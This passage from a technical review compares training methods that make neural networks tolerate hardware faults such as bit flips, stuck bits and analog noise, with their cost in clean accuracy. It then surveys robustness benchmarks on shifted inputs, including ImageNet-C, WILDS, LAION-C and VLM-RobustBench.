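Only full copies of the network protect weights, arithmetic and control together, and only if the copies share nothing important. A design that uses less extra hardware would combine methods, such as error-correcting memory for the weights, checksums for the matrix products and three copies of the controller. At bit error rates near 1%, even this combination fails because the memory code leaves too many weights wrong and the checksums would flag errors in almost every product. A network that has to run on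 such memory needs weights that still work when many of them are slightly wrong, and only training can produce them.

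## Training networks to tolerate faults, and the cost in accuracy

Fault-aware training changes the weights, so the finished network needs no extra circuits or checks. Ordinary training minimises the loss $L(w)$ on the training data without accounting for later changes to the weights. Some fault-aware methods add a penalty on properties that make a network fragile, such as large weights or sharp curvature. Others disturb the weights during training and minimise the loss of the disturbed network. In both cases the weights must fit the data and also tolerate faults, so accuracy without faults may fall. To measure the drop, researchers train the same network with and without the method and compare the results.

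### Weight penalties

The simplest methods penalise large weights. They minimise one of these two sums:

$$L(w) + \lambda \sum_i w_i^2 \ \ \text{(L2 penalty)}, \qquad L(w) + \lambda \sum_i |w_i| \ \ \text{(L1 penalty)}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two neurons carry the same signal. The next layer can read one of them with a weight of 1, or both with weights of 0.5. The squared weights add up to 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so an L2 penalty favours splitting the weight. This reduces the damage if one connection fails, as with the split units described earlier. The absolute values add up to 1 in both cases, so an L1 penalty does not favour splitting.

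Duddu and colleagues compared networks trained with and without a weight penalty. The weights of the penalised network varied about a tenth as much as those of the unpenalised one. When half of the filters in a convolutional network output zero, accuracy was 79.90% with the penalty and 51.43% without it.

The effect on clean accuracy depends on the strength of the penalty. In one series of tests, an L2 penalty of 0.0001 raised clean accuracy from 88.90% to 89.89%, while a penalty of 0.1 lowered it to 65.74%. An L1 penalty of 0.01 lowered clean accuracy from 89.53% to 70.37%. A strong penalty keeps the weights so small that the network cannot fit even its training data.

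### Two-phase training

To get the benefit of a strong penalty without this loss, Duddu and colleagues split the network into a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a classifier, which turns that list into a class. In the first phase, they train only the feature extractor, without labels, alongside two helper networks.

One helper network learns to reconstruct the image $x$ from the features. Training adjusts this network and the feature extractor to reduce the squared error $\lVert x - x' \rVert^2$, where $x'$ is the reconstruction. The other helper, the discriminator, learns to distinguish real features from random numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The feature extractor learns to produce features that the discriminator classifies as random numbers, which pushes the features towards that distribution and leaves fewer gaps between them. In the second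 phase, the researchers attach the classifier to the feature extractor and train both with labels.

They tested the method on two networks for FashionMNIST (small greyscale images of clothing) and two for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The two-phase networks had the highest clean accuracy in all four cases, by 0.06 to 0.83 percentage points. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, the method reached 87.58%, compared with 87.21% with an L2 penalty, 77.78% with an L1 penalty and 86.11% with no penalty.

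The two-phase networks were also more accurate with faults. When 68% of the hidden neurons output zero, accuracy was 84.60% with two-phase training, 78.51% with an L2 penalty and 51.09% with an L1 penalty. Duddu and colleagues conclude that their method improves fault tolerance "without loss in classification accuracy".

### Limits of the no-loss claim

The clean accuracies support the claim that these networks lost no accuracy. They are weaker evidence of a gain, because 0.37 points is only 37 of the 10,000 test images, and a second training run could easily differ by that much. All the images were small and came from only ten classes, so the result may not hold for harder tasks.

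The evidence for tolerance covers only faults that set a weight, a filter or a neuron's output to zero, because the tests simulated no others. Such a fault causes an error no larger than the value it replaces. The tests left out flipped exponent bits, which can cause larger errors, and spreading the work over many weights does not protect against them.

Neither phase of the training includes any faults, so any tolerance to them is a side effect. The discriminator only measures how far the features are from a Gaussian distribution, although Duddu and colleagues compare training against it to minimising the largest deviation that a fault can cause.

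They also propose a shortcut for measuring tolerance, the generalization gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. A large gap means the network has fitted peculiarities of its training images, and they argue that such a network relies too heavily on a few weights. The two-phase networks had the smallest gap in all four comparisons.

Measuring the gap is a poor substitute for injecting faults. On both FashionMNIST networks, the gaps of the L1 and L2 versions differed by less than one point, but with 68% of the neurons dead, their accuracies differed by 27 points. (The clean accuracies implied by that test match FashionMNIST.) The L1 network whose clean accuracy had fallen to 70.37% had the smallest gap in the penalty tests, 0.12 points.

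### Weight clipping and random bit flips

Bit errors in low-voltage memory are harder to tolerate because a flipped bit can make a weight larger as well as smaller. Stutz and colleagues train networks for such memory in three steps, the first of which is to choose the integer format carefully. They found that small details of how a program converts weights to integers greatly affected how much damage bit errors did, even when accuracy without bit errors was the same.

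The second step is weight clipping, which keeps every weight between $-w_{\max}$ and $w_{\max}$ during training. Suppose most weights in a layer are around 0.05 but the largest is 1. An 8-bit format must cover the whole range, so a flipped sign bit moves any weight in the layer by about 1, or 20 times the typical weight. With $w_{\max} = 0.1$, the same flip moves a weight by only 0.1, or twice the typical weight.

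Clipping helps because it removes the few large weights and makes the network rely on many small ones instead, which Stutz and colleagues describe as redundancy. Shrinking every weight tenfold would not help, because the errors would be just as large relative to the weights.

The third step is to flip random bits during training. In outline, the program minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde w}\big[L(\tilde w)\big]$$

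where $\tilde w$ is a copy of the stored weights in which each bit has flipped with probability $p$. The program draws new flips for each batch, computes the gradient with the damaged copy, and uses it to update the intact weights.

On CIFAR-10, the three steps together allow about 20% less energy use with 8-bit weights, while accuracy falls by less than 0.8 points. With 4-bit weights, energy use falls by about 30% and accuracy by less than 2 points. These losses appear to include the effect of bit errors at the lower voltage, so accuracy without bit errors probably falls by less.

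The bit flips used in training have to be random if the network is to work on different chips. Earlier researchers had measured which memory cells fail on a particular chip and trained the network around them, but Stutz and colleagues found that such networks did not tolerate the error patterns of other chips or other voltages. Networks trained with random flips tolerated both, so a manufacturer could install the same weights on every chip.

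Bit flips chosen to do the most damage remain a problem. Stutz and colleagues search for the most harmful flips during training and minimise the loss with those flips in place. With up to 320 chosen flips, a CIFAR-10 network trained this way had an error rate of 26.22%, compared with more than 90% for an unprotected network, but that is still too high for most applications.

### Random flips in activations

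Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training*, used a similar method for chips exposed to radiation. They flipped bits in weights, inputs and layer outputs while training two classifiers with 8-bit integers. With a one-point loss of accuracy allowed, MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, withstood three times as many flips on CIFAR-10 when trained this way as when trained normally. A small digit classifier withstood just over 50% more.

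The researchers assumed that the hardware protects the control logic and the 32-bit integers used for running sums and added constants. In earlier tests with ordinary networks, these 32-bit values had been the most sensitive to errors. Flipping their bits during training also made the scale factors of the 8-bit format unstable. Training therefore addressed only errors in the less sensitive values.

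They report identical clean accuracy with and without the method. This may mean very little, because they trained and tested each network with the same number of flips. A network tested with no flips would therefore have been trained with none, just like an ordinary network. To show that tolerance does not reduce clean accuracy, they would need to train a network with many flips and test it with none.

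### Training for one faulty chip

If a fault is permanent and its location is known, training can work around it. Biswas, Singhal and colleagues do this for weights of 3 or 4 bits in *Regularization-based Framework for Quantization-, Fault- and Variability-Aware Training* (2025). A stuck bit halves the number of values that a weight can take. For example, if a 4-bit weight can normally be any whole number from 0 to 15 and the bit worth 4 is stuck at 0, the weight can only be 0 to 3 or 8 to 11. A weight that should be 6 then has to become 3 or 8.

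Their objective adds a penalty for the distance between each weight and its nearest possible value:

$$L(w) + \lambda \sum_i a_i \min_{q \,\in\, V_i} (w_i - q)^2$$

Here $V_i$ is the set of values that the faulty memory can still hold for weight $i$, and $a_i$ balances the layers. The paper's formula expresses the same idea, but uses a large constant to rule out the impossible values. The penalty pulls the example weight towards 8, while training on the ordinary loss adjusts the other weights to compensate. Every four passes through the data, the program also moves the affected weights to their nearest possible values.

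A 4-bit ResNet-18 with 10% of its bits stuck scored 67.34% on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Without faults, the network scored 69.6% in both 4-bit and full precision. At this fault rate, about 34% of 4-bit weights have at least one stuck bit. On CIFAR-10, a 3-bit network with 20% of its bits stuck scored 92%, one point below the full-precision version, although about half of its weights had a stuck bit. The first and last layers did not use the low-bit format, so they probably had no stuck bits.

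The main drawback of this method is the work it requires, because the manufacturer has to map the faults on each chip and train a separate set of weights for it. For ImageNet, that training took 20 more passes through the data. New faults would require more training. This may be reasonable for a single expensive device, but random-flip training looks more practical for a product that sells in the millions.

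Biswas and colleagues use the same approach for analog memory, which stores each weight bit as an electrical resistance that varies from device to device. When the resistances varied by 40% and the training program was given their values, the ImageNet network scored 67.4%.

### Random and worst-case weight noise

Some analog chips store a whole weight as one electrical quantity, so every weight is always slightly wrong. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, a study from Sandia National Laboratories, compare two ways of training for this. The first is random weight perturbation, which minimises the average loss under random noise:

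$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[L(w + \epsilon)\big], \qquad \epsilon \text{ normal with mean zero}$$

The researchers express the noise size, $\sigma$, as a fraction of the largest weight in each filter, so making all the weights larger doesn't reduce the noise's relative effect. By the earlier formula for small noise, this objective is roughly the clean loss plus a penalty on curvature.

The second method, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), minimises the loss after the most harmful small change to the weights:

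$$\max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert \le \rho} L(w + \epsilon)$$

Finding the exact maximum would take too long, so SAM moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. Computing two gradients per step roughly doubles the work.

The main tests used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes. The table shows accuracy in percent for part of the results, averaged over three trained networks and ten samples of test noise:

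| Training | No test noise | Test noise 0.02 | Test noise 0.05 | Test noise 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.31 | 77.24 | 56.21 | 47.09 |
| Random noise, 0.02 | 78.86 | 77.64 | 67.11 | 50.12 |
| Random noise, 0.05 | 78.69 | 77.65 | 70.43 | 56.55 |
| Random noise, 0.08 | 77.05 | 76.24 | 70.96 | 61.36 |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.2$ | 81.15 | 78.71 | 64.36 | 53.61 |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.8$ | 72.34 | 71.04 | 50.85 | 19.02 |

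Training with noise of 0.08 lowered clean accuracy by 2.26 points and raised accuracy under the strongest test noise by 14.27 points. If that test noise were intermittent, this training would improve average accuracy whenever the noise affected more than about 14% of inputs. On an analog chip the noise is always present, so the clean figure matters only as a warning of what happens if the chip is less noisy than expected. At a test noise of 0.02, for example, the network trained with noise of 0.08 was one point less accurate than the ordinary network.

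SAM with a small $\rho$ improved accuracy in every column, including the one without noise. This is the clearest case of a network becoming more tolerant without losing clean accuracy, although training with random noise gave better results when the test noise was strong.

### Training with more noise than the chip will have

It seems natural to train with the same amount of noise as the chip will have. Jacobson and colleagues argue for more. Their argument starts from a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of theorem that limits the loss of a randomly disturbed network on new data. For small noise with $\sigma_{\text{train}} > \sigma_{\text{test}}$, and with high probability over the choice of training data,

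$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon \sim \sigma_{\text{test}}}\big[L_{\text{new}}(w+\epsilon)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon \sim \sigma_{\text{train}}}\big[L_{\text{train}}(w+\epsilon)\big] + h\!\left(\frac{\lVert w \rVert^2}{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}\right)$$

where $h$ is an increasing function. The left side is the quantity that matters in use, the average loss on new images with the chip's noise. The theorem assumes that the loss on new data curves upwards on average, so that more noise means a higher loss. Raising the noise from $\sigma_{\text{test}}$ to $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ can then only increase the left side. The $h$ term covers the remaining difference between new data and training data.

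More training noise increases the first term on the right, the training loss, but reduces the second, $h$, because a network that works over a wide range of weights cannot depend on fine details of the training images. For example, if raising the training noise from 0.05 to 0.08 increases the first term from 0.30 to 0.40 and reduces the second from 0.50 to 0.30, the limit falls from 0.80 to 0.70.

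However, lowering the limit doesn't guarantee a lower loss, so the evidence has to come from experiments. In these, extra training noise clearly helped when the test noise was strong. At a test noise of 0.07, training with 0.08 gave 61.36% accuracy, compared with 59.39% for training with 0.07. At a test noise of 0.02, training with 0.05 instead of 0.02 raised accuracy by 0.01 points, far less than the variation between noise samples. With no test noise, every amount of training noise lowered accuracy.

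A further test on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, supports the explanation behind the theorem. Among the networks compared, the one trained with noise of 0.08 fitted the training images worst at every noise level but was the most accurate on new images.

### Disturbances that grow during training

SAM with $\rho = 0.8$ did badly even without test noise. Jacobson and colleagues trace this to the start of training, when a large worst-case disturbance quickly drives the weights into a flat region. The gradient there is so small that training stalls before reaching a low loss. Random noise has a similar but weaker effect, because a random direction is usually much less steep than the steepest one.

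Their remedy is to start training with no disturbance and increase it gradually. With test noise of 0.07, increasing it quadratically raised accuracy from 61.36% to 65.27% for random-noise training and from 53.61% to 60.24% for SAM. They chose the final strength and the length of the increase separately for each amount of test noise, so a designer would need to know roughly how noisy the chip is.

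In ordinary training, clean accuracy kept rising until the end, while accuracy under test noise of 0.05 peaked earlier and then declined. The last part of training therefore adds a little clean accuracy but reduces tolerance.

The researchers also simulated two analog memories with more realistic errors. On a resistive memory with large errors, accuracy was 65.61% after ordinary training and 73.96% after training with constant noise of 0.05. The same noise training had lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points. On a type of flash memory with errors about a tenth as large, the ordinarily trained network kept its full accuracy of 79.31%. Training with random noise only lowered that figure, but SAM raised it to 80.28% with a constant disturbance and 80.84% with a growing one.

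### Penalising curvature directly

Random noise and SAM penalise curvature indirectly. Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions*, add it to the objective:

$$L(w) + \alpha\, \mathrm{trace}(H), \qquad \mathrm{trace}(H) = \mathbb{E}\big[v^{\top} H v\big]$$

Each entry of $v$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$, so the contributions of $H$'s off-diagonal entries average to zero, as they do with random weight noise. This makes it possible to estimate the trace without computing all of $H$, which has $10^{14}$ entries for a network with ten million weights. The method focuses on the 50 directions of greatest curvature and applies the penalty only when the curvature is unusually high.

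Like Hong and colleagues, Pranto and colleagues count a weight as vulnerable if a fault in it can cause a one-tenth loss of accuracy. In five networks with 32-bit floating-point weights, their training cut the number of vulnerable weights by 15% to 26%. It also increased the number of chosen bit flips needed to reduce a network to guessing on ImageNet, from 13 to 31 for a ResNet-18 and from 11 to 29 for a ResNet-50.

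They call the differences in clean accuracy negligible, but this is not true of every network. A digit classifier fell from 99.61% to 98.91%, more than doubling its mistakes. The ImageNet ResNet-50 fell from 76.13% to 75.09%. In a later test that added decoy neurons to both versions, the same architecture scored 76.09% and 76.01%, so the usual loss in accuracy may be smaller. One CIFAR-10 network gained 1.25 points.

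Computing curvature made training take four to six times as long for the digit classifiers and ten times as long for the CIFAR-10 network. For large networks, the researchers penalised only the last few layers, so training took 1.18 times as long.

It is unclear why the curvature penalty works on exponent flips, because these move a weight far beyond the region that curvature describes. In the researchers' tests on a small digit classifier, SAM did not reduce the number of vulnerable weights (10,621, compared with 10,544 for ordinary training), while the curvature penalty reduced it to 8,482. SAM also lowered clean accuracy, so its setting may have been poorly chosen. The penalty may work through a side effect, such as making more weights negative, since a huge negative weight often does no harm in a ReLU network.

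### Penalising the damage from a flip

Rahaman and Bhunia (2026), in *LEAN*, a paper from October, penalise an estimate of the damage itself. They estimate the damage to weight $i$ with the earlier first-order formula, $d_i = |g_i|\,\Delta$, where $g_i$ is the slope of the loss and $\Delta$ is the step for a flipped sign bit. In an 8-bit layer this step is about equal to the layer's largest weight, so one outlier makes every sign flip in the layer more harmful. The objective therefore has two penalties:

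$$L(w) + \lambda\,\big(P_{\text{tail}} + 100\,P_{\text{range}}\big)$$

$P_{\text{tail}}$ is the average damage over the 1% of weights with the highest $d_i$. $P_{\text{range}}$ penalises weights that are larger than 99% of the others in their layer, which is a gentler form of weight clipping. The method takes ten extra passes through the data, each requiring about 1.5 times the usual computation.

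Rahaman and Bhunia tested a training penalty on nine combinations of network and image set. It reduced the number of highly sensitive weights by a factor of 5 to 13 and lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.5 percentage points, usually by 0.2 or less. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 80.7% to 80.5%, or to 79.7% with a stronger penalty.

They also checked whether the estimated damage matched the real damage by flipping sign bits one at a time in a CIFAR-10 network. The 100 worst flips they found raised the loss by an average of 0.031 after ordinary training and 0.009 after LEAN. Training with the range penalty alone brought the average to 0.012 and did not reduce clean accuracy.

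The tail penalty was misleading when used alone. At high strength, it reduced the number of apparently sensitive weights to a third, but the actual damage stayed at 0.031 and clean accuracy fell by one point. The penalty lowered the slopes at the trained weights but did not make large changes to those weights any less harmful. Like the generalization gap, a low slope is a poor guide to fault tolerance without fault-injection tests.

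### The dispute over Hessian-aware training

Rahaman and Bhunia retrained a CIFAR-10 network with the method of Pranto and colleagues and found almost no benefit. The share of highly sensitive weights was 1.01%, compared with 1.00% after ordinary training. They then attacked several networks by flipping chosen bits, assuming that an error-correcting code protected the most sensitive 1% of weights. After 200 flips, accuracy was 26% for the ordinary network, 31% for the Hessian-aware network and 95% for LEAN.

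This comparison is inconclusive because Rahaman and Bhunia trained the older method on the same ten-pass schedule as their own, not as Pranto and colleagues had trained it. They also tested 8-bit weights on CIFAR-10, whereas Pranto and colleagues counted vulnerable weights in a 32-bit format and reported their gain against deliberately chosen bit flips on ImageNet.

The results of a single attack also vary widely. Without the code, ten chosen flips reduced the ordinary network to 41% accuracy and the LEAN network to 81%, but a second ordinary network, trained separately, still scored 86%. This test therefore doesn't show that LEAN without the code is better than ordinary training. After 100 flips, all of these networks were at or near chance.

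LEAN's advantage is more convincing with the code. Rahaman and Bhunia repeated its training three times, and each network kept 94% accuracy after 300 chosen flips. Two of the three also survived 500. However, Rahaman and Bhunia did not simulate the code and assumed that it corrects every flip it covers.

There is less evidence about random faults. Rahaman and Bhunia tested only one bit error rate, 6%. With errors in the unprotected weights, a LEAN network scored 90.6% when the code covered 11.9% of the weights and 94.1% when it covered 5.3%. Protecting fewer weights should not help, so these figures probably depend on where the random errors fell.

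### When tolerance costs clean accuracy

Training for fault tolerance doesn't reduce accuracy when the method also prevents overfitting, in which a network learns peculiarities of its training data. Mild weight penalties, SAM with a small $\rho$ and two-phase training all matched or improved on the accuracy of ordinary training in at least some tests. LEAN's range penalty and careful choice of the integer format also caused no measurable loss of accuracy. These methods protect best against limited errors, such as dead neurons or weak noise.

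Training an image network to tolerate frequent but bounded errors, such as those from low-voltage memory, strong analog noise or known stuck bits, usually lowers its accuracy by between a few tenths of a percentage point and about two points. If the chip has such errors, the accuracy gained can be many times greater than the accuracy lost.

The loss of accuracy becomes large when the method leaves the network too little freedom to fit the data. The strongest L2 penalty lowered accuracy by 23 points, and SAM with $\rho = 0.8$ lowered it by 7. Very short number formats can have the same effect. Rahaman and Bhunia reduced an ImageNet ResNet-50 to about 3.3 bits per weight with a clean accuracy of 77.2%. Adapting this compressed format to withstand chosen bit flips lowered clean accuracy to 71.8%.

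Language models may also lose more accuracy, although the evidence is preliminary. LEAN raised perplexity on ordinary text from 11.47 to 12.09 in a model with about 1 billion weights, and from 10.78 to 12.90 in one with 1.5 billion, where the penalty was too strong. Without a code, both models failed after ten chosen flips. With the code, the smaller model had a perplexity of 42 after 50 flips, compared with 122 for ordinary fine-tuning, but after ten flips its perplexity was higher than the ordinary version's.

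The table lists one result from each comparison. "Before" means ordinary training, except in the first row, where it means training with an L2 penalty. The rows are not a ranking because the faults differ so much in severity.

| Method and test | Fault and severity | Clean accuracy, before → after | Result under faults, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-phase training, clothing images (Duddu and colleagues) | 68% of hidden neurons output zero | 88.4% → 89.4% | 78.5% → 84.6% |
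| Clipping and random flips, CIFAR-10, 8-bit (Stutz and colleagues) | Random flips at a voltage that saves 20% of energy | Loss below 0.8 points, apparently including damage from flips | Included in the same figure |
| Clipping and random flips, CIFAR-10, 4-bit (Stutz and colleagues) | Random flips at a voltage that saves 30% of energy | Loss below 2 points, apparently including damage from flips | Included in the same figure |
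| Random flips, CIFAR-10 (Vinck and colleagues) | Flips in 8-bit values, with 32-bit values protected | Reported as identical, but probably not a real test | Three times as many flips for a one-point loss |
| Training around known faults, ImageNet, 4-bit (Biswas and colleagues) | 10% of weight bits stuck | 69.6% before; no fault-free version after | 67.3% after |
| Random noise of 0.08, CIFAR-100 (Jacobson and colleagues) | Weight noise of 0.07 | 79.31% → 77.05% | 47.09% → 61.36% |
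| SAM, $\rho = 0.2$, CIFAR-100 (Jacobson and colleagues) | Weight noise of 0.07 | 79.31% → 81.15% | 47.09% → 53.61% |
| Hessian-aware training, ResNet-50, ImageNet (Pranto and colleagues) | One flip of the top exponent bit | 76.13% → 75.09% | Vulnerable weights: 5.3 million → 4.5 million of 13.8 million tested |
| LEAN, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 8-bit (Rahaman and Bhunia) | 200 chosen flips, with a code over 1% of weights | 95.1% → 94.9% | 26% → 95% |

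## Benchmark tests on shifted inputs

Researchers measure the effect of conditions such as fog by comparing a network's accuracy on shifted images with its accuracy on clean ones, since there is no hardware fault to inject. Some create the shifted images by corrupting ordinary ones with software. Others collect new images, or hold back data from a different place, time or instrument for testing.

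### Simulated damage in ImageNet-C

The best-known test of simulated damage is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the images that researchers normally use to check ImageNet classifiers and damaged copies of them in 15 ways:

| Category | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
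| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each of the 15 corruptions has five severities, which makes 75 damaged versions of the test set. Where possible, the program varies the damage between images, for instance by drawing a new fog cloud each time. Impulse noise, which gives scattered pixels the wrong colours, can come from bit errors, so the list includes one effect of faulty hardware. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the test should measure a network's performance on damage that was not in its training data.

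Some corruptions are harder than others, so they divide each network's errors by those of AlexNet, which dates from 2012. If $E_{s,c}^{f}$ is the error rate of network $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^{f} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

Suppose AlexNet's error rates in fog at five severity levels are 60%, 70%, 80%, 85% and 90%, and a newer network's are 35%, 45%, 55%, 65% and 75%. The sums are 385 and 275, so the newer network's corruption error for fog is 275/385, or 71%. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the corruption errors for all 15 corruptions.

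This apparent gain in robustness may only reflect the newer network's better recognition of objects in any weather. A second measure, the relative corruption error, subtracts the clean error rate from every term before the terms are summed. With clean error rates of 43.5% for AlexNet and 23.9% for the newer network, the sums become 167.5 and 155.5, and the ratio rises to 93%. Fog therefore raises the newer network's error rate by almost as many percentage points as it raises AlexNet's.

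The original results showed the same pattern:

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 |

ResNet-50 made 45% fewer mistakes than AlexNet on clean images but only about 23% fewer on corrupted ones. Its corruption error ranged from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted-glass blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that relative robustness had barely changed between the two designs. The relative measure has a weakness, since a classifier that is always wrong shows no increase in error on corrupted images.

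### New photographs, places and instruments

Inputs can also shift without any visible damage. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets for ImageNet (called ImageNetV2) and CIFAR-10, built by following the original collection procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell significantly on the new images, although the networks that did best on the old test sets almost always did best on the new ones too.

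WILDS (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of tasks that use naturally occurring changes in the inputs. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes three of them. In the first, a network learns from satellite images taken between 2002 and 2013, then classifies images from 2016 to 2018, and is scored on its accuracy in the region of the world where it does worst. In the second, it identifies animals in photographs from automatic cameras at locations absent from the training data, where the angle, lighting and background differ. In the third, it determines whether a tissue sample contains a tumour, and the test samples come from a hospital that stains and scans its slides differently.

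These tests don't depend on a simulation being realistic. But researchers can't control the severity of the shift, and a new hospital may differ from the old ones in several ways at once, so a drop in accuracy has no obvious single cause.

### Current image classifiers

*DINOv3* (2025) compares several large image networks on many of these tests. The researchers kept each trained network fixed and trained only a final layer on ordinary ImageNet images. The table shows accuracy in percent, except in the last column, which shows an error score (lower is better).

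| Network | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Sketches | Difficult photographs (ImageNet-A) | Unusual views and settings (ObjectNet) | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franca | 84.8 | 75.3 | 49.5 | 56.5 | 54.5 | 40.0 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 79.5 | 65.4 | 81.7 | 66.4 | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 81.6 | 71.8 | 84.6 | 78.6 | 30.0 |
| Perception Encoder | 89.3 | 81.6 | 71.9 | 89.0 | 80.2 | 22.7 |
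| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 71.3 | 86.9 | 79.0 | 19.6 |

DINOv3's error score of 19.6 on ImageNet-C is a large improvement on ResNet-50, whether that score is an mCE or a plain error rate. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 implies a plain error rate of at least 33%, because AlexNet was wrong on 43.5% of images even before they were damaged. Other shifts still lower the accuracy of all five networks, by at least seven points on ImageNetV2, which contains ordinary photographs, and by at least 17 points on sketches.

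Smaller networks can still do very badly on images with simulated damage. CLIP is a network that matches images to written descriptions, and it classifies a picture by choosing the class name that fits best. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a mid-sized version scored 66.7% on ordinary ImageNet but only 25.5% on ImageNet-C, which contains the damaged images.

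High scores on ImageNet-C may also have become easier to get. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a huge collection of web images, and easily found noisy, blurred, foggy and heavily compressed pictures. Training on LAION therefore exposes a network to the kinds of damage that ImageNet-C is supposed to introduce.

They built a new test from six distortions that are rare even on the web. One rebuilds the image as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, another cuts it into bent vertical lines, and others cover most of it with stickers or geometric shapes. Each distortion has five strengths, the hardest of which were meant to reduce either people or a standard network to guessing. There are only 16 classes, so that people can take the test too, and guessing gives about 6%. The table shows part of the results in percent:

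| Classifier | Main training images | Ordinary ImageNet, 1,000 classes | LAION-C, 16 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.2 | 19.9 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | ImageNet | 82.3 | 33.2 |
| ViT-B, 32-pixel patches | LAION | 85.4 | 36.4 |
| ViT-B, 16-pixel patches | Larger version of ImageNet | 85.5 | 47.1 |
| ViT-H | LAION | 88.6 | 57.3 |
| EVA-G | 30 million images from merged sets | 89.8 | 67.5 |
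| GPT-4o | Not stated | Not tested | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Not stated | Not tested | 50.2 |
| Average person | | | 47.0 |
| Best person | | | 55.2 |

Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. How networks compare with people depends on the distortion. The best person beat every network on mosaics, but on images covered with geometric shapes, EVA-G scored 81.0% and the best person 40.4%. Li and colleagues suspect that networks do well on covered images by using the background that remains visible. This could fail on a road, where the background may be little help in telling whether a pedestrian is present.

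### Vision-language models

Vision-language models answer written questions about images. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested 11 openly available ones with 49 kinds of alteration, most of them at three severities, for 133 settings in total. Their main comparison covers nine of the models on MMBench, whose questions depend heavily on what is in the picture, and MMMU-Pro, whose questions depend more on expert knowledge and reasoning.

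Most mild image alterations did little harm to accuracy on MMBench, but a few did a lot. The worst setting lowered accuracy by 26 to 34 points, depending on the model. The largest losses came from resampling the image and stretching it elastically. Turning the image upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 alterations that had a high-severity version, and inverting the colours lowered accuracy by 10.1 points.

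How bad an image looked to a person was a poor predictor of how much accuracy fell. Strong darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while mild frosted-glass blur lowered it by 8.1. A safety test that starts with mild damage and stops at the first failure would therefore need to cover each type of damage separately, because a network that withstands severe darkening may still fail under mild blur.

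Saxena and colleagues also asked the questions without the image, which shows how much of the accuracy depends on it. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 90.2% with the image and 42.0% without it, so its worst drop, 30.2 points, removed 63% of the benefit of having an image. On MMMU-Pro the worst drops were only 5.6 to 14.5 points, but there the image added only 7 to 17 points. As with the language models that were close to guessing, a small drop can mean that there was little accuracy to lose. The samples were small (869 and 532 questions), so differences of a point or two between models may be due to chance.

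### Accuracy on the line

Across these tables, networks with higher ordinary accuracy tend to have higher shifted accuracy. Miller and colleagues examined this relationship with more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour methods to Transformers. They plotted each model's accuracy on ordinary test data against its accuracy on shifted data. For many shifts the points lay close to a straight line:

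$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{shift}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{clean}}) + b$$

Here $A$ is accuracy and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of a normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. Without this conversion, the line would bend as accuracy approaches 100%.

Suppose $a = 1$ and $b = -0.5$. A network with 90% clean accuracy has $\Phi^{-1}(0.90) = 1.28$, so its expected transformed accuracy under the shift is $1.28 - 0.5 = 0.78$, which corresponds to 78.3% accuracy. At 95% clean accuracy, the expected shifted accuracy is 87.4%. This 5-point gain in clean accuracy corresponds to a gain of about 9 points under the shift, which agrees with the ImageNetV2 finding that gains on the old test set became larger gains on the new one.

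The fit was often close, with the line explaining 99.6% of the variation between models on ImageNetV2, 99.0% for simulated fog on CIFAR-10 and 98.4% for the satellite images. Training a model for longer, using more of the same data or changing the model's size moved it along the line but not off it. The theoretical bound for shifted inputs allows a far wider range of outcomes.

For these shifts, improving either clean accuracy or tolerance usually improved the other. The linear trend does not mean that the loss is small, though, and because it is an observed pattern, it may not hold for a new shift.

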